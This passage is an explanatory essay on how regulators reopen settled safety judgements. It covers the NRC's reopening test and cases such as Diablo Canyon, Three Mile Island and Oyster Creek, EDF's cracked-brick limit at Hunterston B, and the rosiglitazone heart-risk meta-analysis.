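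During the hearing, the company applying for the licence must show that the plant will be safe enough, but once the record has closed, the objector must show that the new evidence deserves a hearing. The NRC wrote this shift in the burden of proof into its regulations, whereas at Thiokol it happened without Lund noticing.

### Why agencies make decisions final

The US Supreme Court gave the classic reason for limiting rehearings in *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Jersey City* (1944), a case about railway fares between Jersey City and New York. The federal railway regulator had allowed a fare increase, and opponents wanted it to consider later developments. Justice Robert Jackson pointed out that time always passes between the close of evidence and the decision, and that facts change in the meantime. If every new fact gave the losing side a right to another hearing, an agency might never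 produce an order that anyone could rely on.

The Court applied Jackson's argument to reactors in *Vermont Yankee* (1978). Part of that case concerned two reactors planned at Midland, Michigan. Opponents had argued that saving energy might make the plant unnecessary, and the NRC's predecessor found their argument too vague to pursue. Federal guidance on the subject later changed, but the agency refused to reopen the licensing proceeding. The Court upheld the refusal. It also criticised objectors who only hint at an issue during a hearing and then attack the decision for ignoring it.

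In *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers* (1987), railway unions had asked the regulator to reconsider a merger decision because they thought it was wrong, but they offered no new evidence. The Supreme Court held that judges cannot review an agency's refusal of such a request. The unions could have appealed the original decision in time, and reviewing the refusal would let anyone extend the appeal deadline by asking the agency to reconsider. If a party asks an agency to reopen a case because of new evidence or changed circumstances, judges can review a refusal, because the party could not have raised those grounds in the first appeal. They overturn the refusal only if the agency has abused its discretion.

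The distinction is harder to apply to a new analysis of old data, such as the comparison of damaged and undamaged shuttle flights, which would have drawn on records that were nearly all old. Finality is also easier to defend for fares than for reactors, because an outdated fare overcharges passengers until the next review, while an outdated judgement about a reactor can lead to an accident. A rule for reactors therefore needs some way to admit serious evidence late.

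### The four requirements

The test for reopening a record is in section 2.326 of the NRC's rules, *Motions to reopen* (2004), in the Code of Federal Regulations. An invented case shows how its parts work together. Six months after a board closes the record on a new reactor, a welder tells local objectors that supervisors signed for inspections nobody carried out.

1. The motion must be timely. If the objectors wait a year after hearing from the welder, they will probably fail. The presiding officer may still consider an "exceptionally grave issue" that arrives late, but does not have to.
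2. The motion must address a significant safety or environmental issue. Uninspected welds in the pipes that cool the reactor would qualify, and uninspected welds in the car park fence would not.
3. The motion must demonstrate that a materially different result would have been likely if the board had seen the evidence the first time. The objectors must show that the board would probably have refused the licence or changed its terms.
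4. Sworn statements must support the motion. They have to come from people who know the facts, such as the welder, or from experts in the right field, and they must address each of the first three requirements separately.

An objector may rely on a confidential informant but must identify that person to the presiding officer and ask for a protective order. A motion to reopen that raises an issue nobody contested at the hearing must also satisfy the rules for late objections.

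The second requirement covers how important the evidence is, and the third and fourth largely cover how strong it is. Timeliness concerns the objector's conduct, not the danger, so without the exception for grave issues, true and serious evidence could be rejected because the objector filed it late.

The NRC first wrote the test into its regulations in 1986, calling reopening an "extraordinary action". It had used a similar test in earlier cases, including Diablo Canyon and Three Mile Island, but the third requirement was worded more mildly. The current rule requires that a different result would have been *likely*, whereas in 1985 the NRC asked whether one *might* have been reached.

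### Diablo Canyon

Pacific Gas and Electric built the two Diablo Canyon reactors on the California coast, less than three miles from an offshore fault, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). In September 1981, days after the NRC had licensed the first reactor for low-power tests, the company found that its engineers had used the wrong drawings to calculate how some equipment would withstand an earthquake. The NRC suspended the licence and ordered a review of the design.

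The San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a local group, then joined other objectors and the Governor of California in asking to reopen the record on quality assurance, the system of checks that should have caught the mistake. The NRC's Appeal Board, which reviewed licensing decisions at the time, agreed to reopen it on design quality assurance. In May 1983 the objectors and the Governor filed new motions about construction quality assurance, which the board described as claiming significant new evidence of deficiencies. After four days of hearings on whether to reopen the record, the board refused because it found that the objectors had not presented new evidence of a significant safety issue. The objectors filed two more motions in 1984.

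In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1984), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit concluded that the NRC had acted within its discretion "in all but two minor respects". The Environmental Law Reporter's digest of the ruling, *Deukmejian v. NRC*, lists the court's reasons for leaving the construction record closed. The company had already corrected some of the alleged deficiencies, and the last motion, which alleged a pattern of them, did not show that the quality assurance programme had failed. The objectors also raised further design problems with the piping, but the court found that the NRC had fully considered these and that the company had fixed the real ones on the advice of a peer review group.

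The pattern argument is stronger than this treatment suggests. A repaired weld is no longer dangerous, but it is still evidence that inspectors missed a fault and may have missed others. Quality assurance matters mainly because of the faults nobody has found yet. But the court was right that a list of faults proves little by itself, since any large construction project has faults and a working quality assurance programme finds and records them. The objectors needed to show that the rate of missed faults was unusually high, which would have required a fair sample of the whole plant.

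One of the two "minor respects" matters for the reopening test. The NRC had separate proceedings for the low-power and full-power licences, and it judged the construction complaint against the low-power licence as if it were a motion to reopen the full-power record. The court held that this was a mistake because an objector must show more to reopen a record than to get a first hearing. The chance to ask for reopening therefore could not replace a hearing the objectors were entitled to. The objectors still got no relief, and the licences stood.

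Judge Patricia Wald dissented in part. Nine judges later reheard one question, whether the NRC had to give the Mothers for Peace a hearing on how an earthquake might interfere with an evacuation after a nuclear accident. They split five to four. The majority held that the NRC did not have to, at least where the earthquake coincided with the accident but did not cause it, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1986). Judge Robert Bork put the chance of both events falling in the same week during the plant's life at about one in 6.5 million, the Los Angeles Times reported in *NRC Didn't Need Diablo Quake Hearing, Court Says*.

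Bork put the yearly chance of an earthquake near San Luis Obispo at one in 50. His result follows if the plant runs for 40 years and has a one in 100,000 chance of a serious accident each year. The chance of an earthquake and a serious accident in the same given week is then (1/50 ÷ 52) × (1/100,000 ÷ 52), and multiplying by the 2,080 weeks in 40 years gives about one in 6.5 million.

The multiplication is valid only if earthquakes do not cause accidents. An earthquake strong enough to damage the reactor could also block the roads, so an accident and blocked roads would tend to happen together. The estimate therefore relied on another safety claim, that the plant would survive an earthquake. In 1981, an error in the calculations supporting that claim had led the NRC to suspend the licence. The NRC had accepted the corrected design by 1984, so it was not unreasonable to rely on the claim,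 but anyone who still doubted the design had reason to doubt the low odds too.

### Three Mile Island Unit 1

On 28 March 1979 an accident severely damaged Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Unit 1, the plant's other reactor, was shut for refuelling at the time. That July the NRC ordered Unit 1 to stay shut until a public hearing established that its owner could run it safely. The NRC had in effect reopened its own safety claim for Unit 1 and imposed the strictest interim measure it had.

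The NRC expected the hearing to take 60 days, but it took 155, according to *In Re Three Mile Island Alert, Inc* (1985), a ruling by the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania. The record grew to more than 100,000 pages. A central question was whether the managers were competent and honest, and several pieces of evidence on this arrived late or never reached the hearing.

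The most serious allegation concerned leak tests. Every 72 hours, operators had to measure how much water was leaking from the reactor's cooling system. If unexplained leakage exceeded one gallon a minute, they had to begin shutting the reactor down. Harold Hartman, a control room operator at Unit 2, said that he and his colleagues had struggled to get a passing result for months before the accident. He said they repeated the test until it passed, secretly added water or hydrogen to distort it, and threw away the failing results.

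Hartman told the NRC about the leak tests in May 1979. The agency began to investigate only after he repeated his claims on television in March 1980, and it stopped a month later because the Justice Department had opened a criminal case. NRC staff discouraged the parties from raising the tests at the hearing. In August 1981 the licensing board found the management fit to run Unit 1, subject to the outcome of the criminal investigation. In February 1984 the company, Metropolitan Edison, pleaded guilty to falsifying leak data.

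The board reopened the record once, in October 1981, after learning that operators had cheated in licensing exams. It had a special master take evidence and then added five conditions to the restart. The Appeal Board went further, ordering hearings on the leak tests in 1983 and on three other issues in 1984. In February 1985 the commissioners who head the NRC overruled it.

The commissioners applied the three-part test and decided that the falsified leak tests at Unit 2 were no longer significant for Unit 1. They judged this by whether the people responsible would be running the restarted reactor. A new company, GPU Nuclear, had taken over, and 235 of its 435 key staff had joined after the accident. The commissioners also barred people who had operated Unit 2 before the accident from responsible posts at Unit 1 unless the commission gave permission. They exempted Michael Ross, Unit 1's manager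 of operations, who had also been licensed to work at Unit 2. An NRC investigation had found that he took no part in the falsification. The commissioners moved the question of who else was to blame to a separate proceeding, and on 29 May 1985 they allowed Unit 1 to restart under 155 conditions.

A review of 645 leak tests at Unit 1 had found 38 improper ones. The commissioners noted that only three of the 38 would have shown too much leakage if done correctly, so the operators had little reason to cheat. The Third Circuit agreed that the lack of motive was some evidence of innocence, but said it would not clear operators who had in fact cheated.

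Norman and Marjorie Aamodt, whose case the court decided in the same ruling, relied on interviews they had conducted in three areas near Three Mile Island. They reported damaged vegetation, symptoms of radiation sickness and more cancers than expected, and argued that the accident had released more radiation than officially estimated. The federal Centers for Disease Control reviewed their methods for the NRC and found that the interviews were unsystematic and the study had no comparison group. It also said that cancers caused by the accident would not have appeared so soon. The Aamodts replied that much of the monitoring data from the first fifteen hours was missing and that radiation could have escaped by routes nobody measured. The NRC found that their motion failed all three parts of the test. The missing data did weaken the official estimates, but it was not evidence that more radiation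 had escaped than estimated, and the objections to the study were serious.

The court upheld every refusal, and the majority wrote that at some point "proceedings must terminate in outcomes." The court asked only whether the commissioners had used reliable information, reasoned logically and explained themselves. The Appeal Board and the commissioners had disagreed about the Unit 1 tests, but the court said that reasonable people could differ on them and that this did not make the decision arbitrary. It also let the commissioners use evidence from outside the hearing record when deciding whether to reopen it, because otherwise they would usually have to take an objector's allegations at face value.

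Judge Arlin Adams dissented. He accepted that objectors should meet a demanding test to reopen an issue that a board has already heard, but no board had heard the leak-test issue. The parties had known about it in 1981 and had postponed it because of the criminal case, and Adams said the NRC had now "transformed a postponement into a cancellation". In his view, the 155 conditions amounted to changing the licence, which gave the objectors a statutory right to a hearing on every important issue. The majority replied that the NRC had only lifted a suspension and had not changed the licence.

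Adams also thought the refusal was wrong under the ordinary test. The commissioners had relied on a prosecutor's statement that the evidence "does not indicate" that senior managers knew of the falsification. Adams pointed out that this falls short of saying they did not know. The statement came from a plea bargain and rested on secret grand jury evidence that neither the court nor the NRC could check. Several operators had testified that Ross, who was known for his attention to detail, must have known about it. Adams would have had Ross questioned in public.

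Adams has the better argument about the procedure, because finality is fair to objectors when they have already had a chance to be heard, and they had not had one on the leak tests. It is less clear that a hearing would have kept Unit 1 shut. The commissioners had removed nearly everyone who could have been involved, and a finding against Ross could have led to his removal rather than another year of closure. The objectors also had more influence than their lost motions suggest, since the court credited them with helping to shape the 155 conditions. Unit 1 restarted in October 1985, after being shut for more than six years.

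### Oyster Creek

The test had become a regulation by the time of the next major ruling, on Oyster Creek in New Jersey. It was the oldest commercial nuclear plant running in the United States, and in 2005 its operator applied to run it for another twenty years. The dispute was over the drywell, a steel shell about 100 feet tall that surrounds the reactor and has to contain the steam if a pipe breaks. Engineers had found corrosion in it in the late 1980s.

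Local and environmental groups first complained that the operator planned no further ultrasonic measurements of the shell's thickness in the corroded region. The operator responded, before anyone ruled on the complaint, by promising a series of measurements. The groups then argued that this programme missed some badly corroded areas, but the NRC held that they were too late. On a related complaint about the lowest part of the shell, the NRC reasoned that if the improved plan was inadequate, the original plan must have been inadequate too, so the groups should have challenged it at the start.

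In *New Jersey Environmental Federation v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2011), the Third Circuit upheld each refusal to reopen a reactor licensing record. The petitioners had tried to reopen it several times after it closed.

- NRC staff warned that a simplified method of calculating metal fatigue could underestimate wear if engineers applied it wrongly. The groups' expert wrote that he expected it had done so at Oyster Creek. The licensing board called this speculation, and the operator had meanwhile run a fuller calculation that confirmed the original result.
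- An inspection found a rust stain and a small blister in the shell's protective coating. Another expert suggested possible causes, but the NRC said his sworn statement lacked a specific factual basis.
- The NRC's own inspector general criticised the way staff documented their reviews of licence renewals. The groups submitted that report without any sworn statements.

One NRC commissioner, Gregory Jaczko, dissented in part and would have let the inspection report into the record. The court was again highly deferential, saying it would not second-guess technical judgements. It did ask the parties whether the meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan, which happened two months before its ruling, changed anything, and concluded that they gave no reason to overturn the renewal.

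In all three disputes, the company fixed or rechecked the problem between its discovery and the ruling, and the evidence then no longer seemed likely to change the result. This is sensible if the only question is whether the plant is safe today, but it means that an objector can be right about a defect, cause the company to correct it and still lose the motion. A tally of failed motions therefore understates how often objectors found real problems, and it doesn't explain why the company or the NRC had not found them first.

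### Proof in the licensee's files

Outsiders struggle to meet the test because the reactor's operator holds most of the evidence. At Oyster Creek, the experts would have needed the operator's measurements and access to the shell to establish what caused the corrosion. They could offer only possible explanations, which the NRC rejected as speculation.

In the Diablo Canyon case, *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, the Mothers for Peace wanted the court to read transcripts of a closed NRC meeting. The majority required independent evidence of wrongdoing first. In a separate opinion, Judge Abner Mikva compared this to a bank that lends only to people who do not need loans. An objector who already had such evidence would have little use for the transcripts.

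The NRC answers that a hearing is only one of its ways to investigate. Its staff can inspect a plant, demand documents and interview workers under oath, whether or not an objector has met any legal test. The Three Mile Island objectors lost their motions but obtained a staff investigation. Reopening the record for every plausible suspicion could also lead to the endless hearings that Jackson feared.

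This division of labour is reasonable as long as the staff do investigate. But Hartman gave the NRC direct testimony from inside the control room, and the agency did little for ten months. An objector who relies on a staff investigation also cannot question the witnesses, and may never learn what the investigators did not ask.

### After the licence is issued

A motion to reopen is used while a licensing case is still under way. Once the case is over, the safety claim can be challenged in two other ways.

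Anyone may petition the NRC under section 2.206 of its rules to change, suspend or revoke a licence. The petition must state the requested action and the facts supporting it. A senior NRC official must then start a proceeding or explain in writing why not. The petitioner cannot appeal to the commissioners, although they may take up the matter themselves, and courts generally treat a refusal as an enforcement decision they cannot review. The Third Circuit noted that a plant ordinarily keeps running during an enforcement proceeding, but the NRC can make an order take effect immediately if safety requires it, as it did with Three Mile Island Unit 1.

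The number of petitions formally granted is a poor measure of how often they succeed, since the NRC can grant part of a petition or deny it because the company has already fixed the problem. Campaigners have also used petitions alongside a licensing case. In 1984 the Government Accountability Project, which supports whistleblowers, asked for an independent audit of Diablo Canyon's design checks and an investigation of the company's management. The commissioners passed the request to their staff, whose reply lists nine supplements to the request filed between March and July (NRC, 1984).

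The NRC can also require changes to a licensed plant on its own initiative, which is called backfitting. Under Section 50.109, it must generally show that a change would substantially increase safety and that the increase justifies the cost. Suppose a new valve costs $20 million and cuts the yearly chance of a severe accident from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000. Over 20 years, it lowers the chance of an accident by about 0.1 percentage points. If an accident would cost $10 billion, the expected saving is $10 million, half the cost of the valve, so on those figures the NRC could not require it.

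The cost test does not apply when a change is needed for "adequate protection" of the public, or to bring a plant into line with its licence or existing rules. In 1987 the D.C. Circuit struck down an earlier version of the rule because it could have let the NRC consider costs when deciding what counts as adequate protection. The NRC rewrote it, and the court upheld the new version in 1989. If the NRC concludes from new evidence that a plant falls below adequate protection, it must therefore act whatever the expense, but if it concludes that the plant is adequately protected and could be safer, the change has to pass the cost test.

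| Route | Who can start it | What it takes | The plant meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion to reopen | A participant in the licensing case | Timely, significant evidence that would probably change the result | May start running before a ruling |
| Section 2.206 petition | Anyone | Facts that justify enforcement | Usually keeps running |
| Backfit | The NRC | A substantial safety gain worth its cost, or a need for adequate protection or compliance | Usually keeps running |

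The last column for motions to reopen reflects *Oystershell Alliance v. NRC* (1986). According to the Environmental Law Reporter, the D.C. Circuit held in that case that the NRC could authorise a plant to run at full power while two such motions were pending.

None of these routes puts a date on the next review of a plant's safety, whereas British operators must review theirs periodically.

### The 2026 rule changes

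In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14300 required the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. In July 2026, the agency proposed a 553-page package that would rewrite parts of its licensing rules, including Part 2 (which contains the reopening test and section 2.206) and Part 50 (which contains the backfit rule). Power Magazine reported in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* that the NRC hoped to consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

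A separate rule on hearings became final first. The NRC published it on 3 November 2026, and it covers cases announced from 3 December, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). Every hearing notice must now include a "Standard Hearing Completion Date", and anyone who raises a new issue after that date must meet the standard for reopening the record. Before that date, the standard for admitting objections stays much the same, though objectors must now identify the legal requirement they think the applicant has failed to meet.

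Cases should also move much faster. The Oyster Creek renewal lasted from 2005 to 2009. Under the new rule, the NRC generally expects to finish licence renewal cases in roughly 11 to 13.5 months. Hearings will begin soon after the NRC admits an objection, without waiting for its staff to finish their technical review. The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) reports that the NRC's general counsel, Matt Pociask, expects hearings to finish before that review or at the same time.

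Pociask's timetable could disadvantage objectors who rely on the staff's findings, as the Oyster Creek groups did when the staff warned about the fatigue calculation. If the staff find a flaw late in their review, the completion date may already have passed. Objectors who want a hearing on that flaw would then have to show that it would probably have changed the result, even if they could not have raised it earlier.

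## Hunterston B: a safety case with a written limit

Under the NRC's test, someone has to find new evidence and persuade a board that it would probably have changed the result. At Hunterston B, a nuclear power station in North Ayrshire, Scotland, the operator, EDF Energy, had stated in its safety case how many cracked bricks it would allow in a reactor core. In March 2018 an inspection of Reactor 3, one of the station's two reactors, indicated that the number of cracked bricks exceeded that limit. EDF kept the reactor shut for over two years while it wrote a new safety case. In August 2020 the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator, allowed the reactor to run for about six months.

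### How a graphite core ages

Both reactors were advanced gas-cooled reactors, a British design that uses graphite to slow neutrons and carbon dioxide gas to cool the fuel. Each core had about 3,000 graphite fuel bricks, 825 millimetres tall and 460 across, according to ONR's *Agreement to NP/SC 7766 Stage Submission 1* (2020), the report that supported the restart decision. Fuel sat in vertical channels through the bricks, and 81 control rods slid through separate channels between them.

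Neutrons from the fuel gradually shrink the bricks, which builds up stress inside them. The stress concentrates at the keyways, the grooves on the outside of each brick where keys lock it to its neighbours. Late in a reactor's life, a crack can start at the root of a keyway and spread through the full height and thickness of the brick. Engineers call this a keyway root crack. EDF found the first one at Hunterston in 2014, in an unusually vulnerable type of brick, and the first in an ordinary brick in October 2015.

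A brick with one narrow crack still behaves much as if it were intact. Bricks with two or more cracks can shift, and enough of them could bend the channels. A control rod might then jam on its way into the core, or fuel might stick while a machine was moving it. Loose pieces of graphite could also block the gas that cools the fuel. EDF therefore had to show that rods and fuel would move freely and that gas would reach the fuel in normal running, during faults, and after a once-in-10,000-years earthquake.

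Twelve of the station's control rods served as a backup because they were flexible enough to enter a badly distorted core. They could shut the reactor down by themselves, and nitrogen gas could keep it shut down in the longer term. EDF did not rely on this backup in its safety case, because it claimed that all the rods would go in.

### The limit and the inspection

In the safety case that ONR had accepted for Reactor 3, EDF undertook to keep the number of cracked bricks within an operational allowance of 350. EDF had shown by analysis that the core would still work safely with 700 cracked bricks, the damage tolerance level. The gap between the two numbers allowed for forecasting errors. EDF used inspections and a computer model to work out how long the reactor could run before its next inspection without passing 350.

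Before the March 2018 inspection, EDF also told ONR how it would respond to different results. ONR's *Return to service safety case for Reactor 4 following core inspection results* (2019) lists three responses. If the results matched expectations, the reactor would restart as planned. If they were slightly worse, it might run for a shorter time. If they were well outside expectations, such as more than 13 newly cracked bricks, it would need a new safety case. The inspection found 25 newly cracked bricks. Fourteen had new keyway root cracks, and the other eleven had cracked because a neighbouring brick had, a process known as induced cracking that EDF's forecasts had left out.

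Crews had inspected only a small part of the core, so the total was an estimate. EDF's best estimate for Reactor 3 was 377 cracked bricks, according to The Ferret's *Safety fears as Hunterston’s cracked nuclear reactors start to crumble*. ONR used EDF's higher figure of 505, which EDF was 99.9 per cent confident the true number did not exceed. Both figures were above the allowance of 350. Crews can inspect the channels only when the reactor is shut down, so Reactor 3 had probably passed its allowance while still running.

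The accounts differ on whether the limit alone kept the reactor shut. EDF's *Hunterston B Update* (2018) announced on 2 May that Reactor 3 "could return to operation" but would stay offline while the company worked on the longer-term case. ONR welcomed that decision in *Hunterston B Reactor 3* (2018). ONR's later report places the result under the third route, which required a new case before any restart, and adds that EDF decided after consulting the regulator. So EDF formally chose to keep the reactor shut, but the criteria it had set beforehand left it little choice.

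At Hunterston, the crack count was enough to put the burden of proof back on EDF, without anyone having to prove that Reactor 3 was dangerous. In November 2018 ONR even said that safe operation "was ensured" because the case showed a significant margin beyond the limit, the BBC reported in *Over 350 cracks found in Hunterston B nuclear reactor*. An American objector would have struggled to reopen a licensing record after a statement like that. EDF needed ONR's agreement to change the limit, whereas the booster manager at Marshall could waive the launch constraint he had imposed himself.

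If ONR was right that the reactor was safe throughout, EDF lost 29 months of electricity generation under this arrangement because the limit was cautious and the forecast was wrong.

### Proving safety again

EDF inspected more of the core that summer and eventually covered about 30 per cent of the fuel channels. It found two further problems that the accepted case had not addressed. Some bricks seemed likely to split into three or more parts, and cracking had released fragments of graphite up to several centimetres long. At least once, fragments had reached the bottom of a fuel channel.

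Reactor 4 returned to service first. Its core was about nine months younger than Reactor 3's, and after an inspection in October 2018 the cautious estimate was 319 cracked bricks, still within the allowance. The number would soon have exceeded that allowance, so EDF proposed a higher one. In August 2019 ONR let the reactor run for four months, which would leave it no more cracked than Reactor 3 already was. Later inspections of Reactor 4, and of two similar reactors at Hinkley Point B in England, found cracking within the new forecasts.

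Reactor 3 was harder to justify because no other reactor of its type had such a damaged core. EDF's new case had no allowance, and it limited the reactor's total burn-up, a measure of the energy its fuel has produced, to a level it would reach after about six months. The new limit of 700 cracks given in some accounts applies to Reactor 4.

| | Reactor 3, old case | Reactor 4, August 2019 | Reactor 3, August 2020 |
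|---|---|---|---|
| Operational allowance (cracked bricks) | 350 | 700 | None |
| Damage tolerance level (cracked bricks) | 700 | 1,331 | 1,331 |
| Cautious estimate of cracked bricks | 505 in 2018 | 319 | 570 |
| Further operation allowed | None after March 2018 | About 4 months | About 6 months |

EDF added induced cracking to its forecast and predicted that Reactor 3 would have no more than 781 cracked bricks after six months. ONR's independent advisers predicted 760. The forecasts differed more for the worst bricks, those with three or more full cracks. EDF expected at most 9 and the advisers 24. No inspection had yet found such a brick, and ONR's graphite inspector took the lack of data as a reason to keep each period of operation short.

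The earthquake analysis caused the most trouble. While revising its model, EDF found that it had not properly allowed for the building's rocking motion, and that the keys joining the ends of the bricks could be up to 45 per cent weaker than it had assumed. With both corrections, the model predicted that the 1-in-10,000-year earthquake would overload about 400 of these connections. Roughly half were in layers where many bricks had already cracked, so the shaking could leave another 200 bricks with two or more cracks. EDF expected 49 such bricks before the earthquake, so the total would be about 250, close to the tolerance level of 300. That total did not include damage to the keys along the sides of the bricks.

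ONR's *An operational safety case for Hunterston B R3 to a core burn-up* (2020), the graphite inspector's assessment, records that EDF had to supply significant further evidence on this point before the review could continue. EDF recalculated the strength of the end connections and argued that they were about 50 per cent stronger than its cautious figure. This lowered the estimate of extra damage to about 100 bricks, including damage to the side keys, and the total to about 150, half the tolerance level. The inspector accepted this, partly because the model also ignored friction, which would have reduced the forces. He still rated the original submission amber and warned that EDF's method was approaching its limits.

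The short period of operation also reduced the risk from an earthquake. An event expected once in 10,000 years has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening in any six months.

ONR approved the restart of Reactor 3 on 27 August 2020. In April 2021 it allowed each reactor to run for a final period of about six months before its fuel was removed, according to World Nuclear News' *Hunterston B cleared for six months of operation* (2021). The station stopped generating for good in January 2022.

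### Review by the calendar

British nuclear operators must also reopen their safety cases on a schedule. Their site licences require a periodic safety review, which takes place about every ten years. The operator compares the whole plant with current standards, examines how it has aged and what operators have learned from experience, and considers whether it can run safely for the next ten years. ONR then assesses the review and can press for improvements. The review takes place on schedule even if nobody has reported a fault or produced new evidence.

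A scheduled review can catch changes that would never trigger a written limit. Safety standards rise and small modifications accumulate without any single event that would justify reopening the case. But ten years is too long to wait when damage spreads quickly. Reactor 3 went from its first crack in an ordinary brick to more than 350 cracked bricks in under two and a half years. ONR recognised this, and explained in a statement quoted by Nuclear Engineering International that how long each reactor could run depended on the findings at each inspection. A written limit lets the operator respond quickly to a danger it has foreseen and can measure, and periodic reviews give it a chance to notice dangers it left out. The EU's code of practice for AI models also calls for conditions under which a safety justification no longer holds.

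### Did EDF move the boundary of safety?

Campaigners objected that EDF had exceeded one limit and that ONR had responded by approving a higher one. When ONR cleared Reactor 4 to restart, the Celtic League, a campaign group, complained in Transceltic's *Hunterston* that "the regulator has allowed the safety margins to be relaxed". A critic quoted by The Ferret in 2018 had asked why a new case that allowed far more cracks should be more reliable than the one that had just failed.

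They had some grounds for suspicion. The new case for Reactor 3 involved only new calculations of what the same cracked core could withstand, with no physical change to the plant. The Institution of Mechanical Engineers (IMechE) reported that EDF had previously asked ONR to raise a different limit, on how much weight the graphite bricks in another reactor could lose, from 6.2 to 8 per cent.

ONR answered that the allowance had never marked the point where the core became unsafe. Its inspector called it "effectively arbitrary", a level chosen to lie above the expected damage and well below the tolerance level. He described even the new tolerance level of 1,331 as a limit of EDF's method rather than a hard limit on what the core could tolerate.

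This answer is convincing for the figure of 350. The accepted case had analysed 700 cracked bricks before the count exceeded the allowance, so ONR did not invent the extra margin afterwards. The answer is weaker for the 2020 restart because the forecast of 781 also exceeded the old tolerance level, so permission depended entirely on the new analysis.

The totals also make the change look larger than it was. The old tolerance level allowed up to 350 bricks with two full cracks, while the new one for Reactor 3 allowed 300 with two or more. Most of the increase came from bricks with a single crack, which distort the core much less. But the new figure included up to 100 bricks with three or more cracks, a type of damage the old case had not justified.

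ONR's inspector thought dropping the allowance made no practical difference, since the burn-up limit would still end the period of operation. A burn-up limit is easier to enforce, because operators can track burn-up while the reactor is running. But unlike a burn-up limit, the allowance also tested EDF's understanding of the core, and exceeding it in 2018 showed that the forecast was wrong.

The dates of the documents do not show whether EDF was extending its analysis or only raising the allowance to accommodate the damage. EDF had drafted three increases to the allowance before the March 2018 inspection, though ONR had not approved them, so it did not invent the increase afterwards as an excuse. But EDF's stated strategy was to justify higher levels of damage as the core aged, so it expected the allowance to rise with the number of cracks.

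Measurements of the core are more useful, because a crack count is only an indirect sign of whether the rods will go in. If the channels had bent more than predicted at around 500 cracked bricks, or the rods had started to slow, the limit of 350 would have been close to a real boundary. If the channels stayed nearly straight, ONR's account would be more credible. EDF calculated that, in normal operation, the channels could distort about five times as much as it expected before they obstructed a rod. Another test was whether the reactor's next inspection would find the number and types of cracks EDF had forecast before the restart.

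Neither check provides much evidence about a severe earthquake, and EDF acknowledged that monitoring gave only limited support to that part of its case. The calculations were also less reassuring for earthquakes. When EDF ran its model with ten random arrangements of 1,331 cracked bricks, the smallest margin for the control rods ranged from 1.8 down to 1, where 1 means no room to spare. ONR had obtained independent estimates of two of the model's inputs, the number of cracks and the gaps between bricks. The most direct further evidence would be an independent calculation of how the whole cracked core moves in an earthquake, checked against shaking tests on a scale model.

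## Rosiglitazone: a drug's safety reopened and closed again

Regulators cannot count the heart attacks a diabetes drug may have caused the way EDF could count the cracked bricks in Hunterston's core, because many people with diabetes have heart attacks anyway and no examination shows which ones the drug caused. They have to compare groups of patients, and the result can depend on a handful of cases and on who classified them. One example is rosiglitazone, a type 2 diabetes drug that GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold as Avandia. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1999, restricted it in 2010 and ended its last special controls in 2015, by which time few Americans were taking it. European regulators suspended it altogether.

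### Approval and early doubts

The FDA approved rosiglitazone because it lowered blood sugar. Nissen and Wolski (2007) pointed out in *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction* that the early trials were too small to show the drug's effect on heart disease, although cardiovascular disease causes more than 65 per cent of deaths among people with diabetes.

Steven Nissen, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, became the drug's most prominent critic. In his BMJ article *Rosiglitazone: a case of regulatory hubris*, Nissen (2013) recalled two worrying results from before approval. The drug raised "bad" cholesterol by an average of 18.6 per cent, and patients who took it had an 80 per cent higher rate of heart problems caused by poor blood supply (a hazard ratio of 1.8). The 95 per cent confidence interval for that ratio, roughly the range of values that fit the data, ran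 from 0.9 to 3.6. This range includes 1, which would mean no difference, so chance could explain the excess.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) had similar data and was more cautious. In 1999 its scientific committee refused to recommend rosiglitazone as a first treatment, and in 2000 the European Union approved it only for patients whose other drugs had failed or were unsuitable. GSK also had to commit to a long-term trial of heart disease and death, called RECORD, according to Pouwels and van Grootheest (2012), in *The rosiglitazone decision process at FDA and EMA. What should we learn?*

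### The 2007 meta-analysis

A meta-analysis combines the results of many trials to detect effects too small to show up in any one of them. Nissen and his colleague Kathy Wolski screened 116 rosiglitazone trials and found 48 that had assigned patients at random, lasted more than 24 weeks and treated every group for a similar time. They then dropped six in which nobody had a heart attack or died of cardiovascular disease.

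The remaining 42 trials covered about 27,800 patients. Thirty-five of the trials came from a public registry on GSK's website, and 26 of those had never appeared in a journal. Pouwels and van Grootheest note that GSK had been required to post its recent trials there, and that the meta-analysis would have been impossible otherwise.

Nissen and Wolski counted 86 heart attacks among patients on rosiglitazone and 72 among the others. The odds ratio was 1.43 (confidence interval 1.03 to 1.98), meaning the odds of a heart attack were 43 per cent higher on the drug. For cardiovascular death the odds ratio was 1.64, but the confidence interval, 0.98 to 2.74, included the possibility of no effect.

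The raw totals, by contrast, show a slightly lower heart attack rate with rosiglitazone, with 86 among 15,560 patients (0.55 per cent) compared with 72 among 12,283 patients (0.59 per cent) in the comparison groups. But these totals combine trials of different lengths, some with unequal groups. In one large trial, 1,456 patients took rosiglitazone and 2,895 took something else, so each year it ran added far more heart attacks to the comparison total than to the rosiglitazone total.

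Nissen and Wolski avoided this by using the Peto method, which compares patients only within each trial. For each trial, they calculated how many of the heart attacks would be expected in the rosiglitazone group if the drug made no difference. They subtracted this expected number, *E*, from the observed number, *O*, and added up the differences. The odds ratio is *e* to the power of (*O* − *E*)/*V*, where *O* − *E* is summed over all the trials and *V* is its variance, a measure of how much that total could vary by chance.

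The published interval implies an *O* − *E* of about 12.9 and a *V* of about 36. The result is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level only if *O* − *E* exceeds 1.96 times the square root of *V*, or about 11.8, so it passed by about one. Removing a heart attack from the rosiglitazone group lowers *O* by one and *E* by about 0.5, so about three wrong diagnoses out of 158 would have made the result non-significant.

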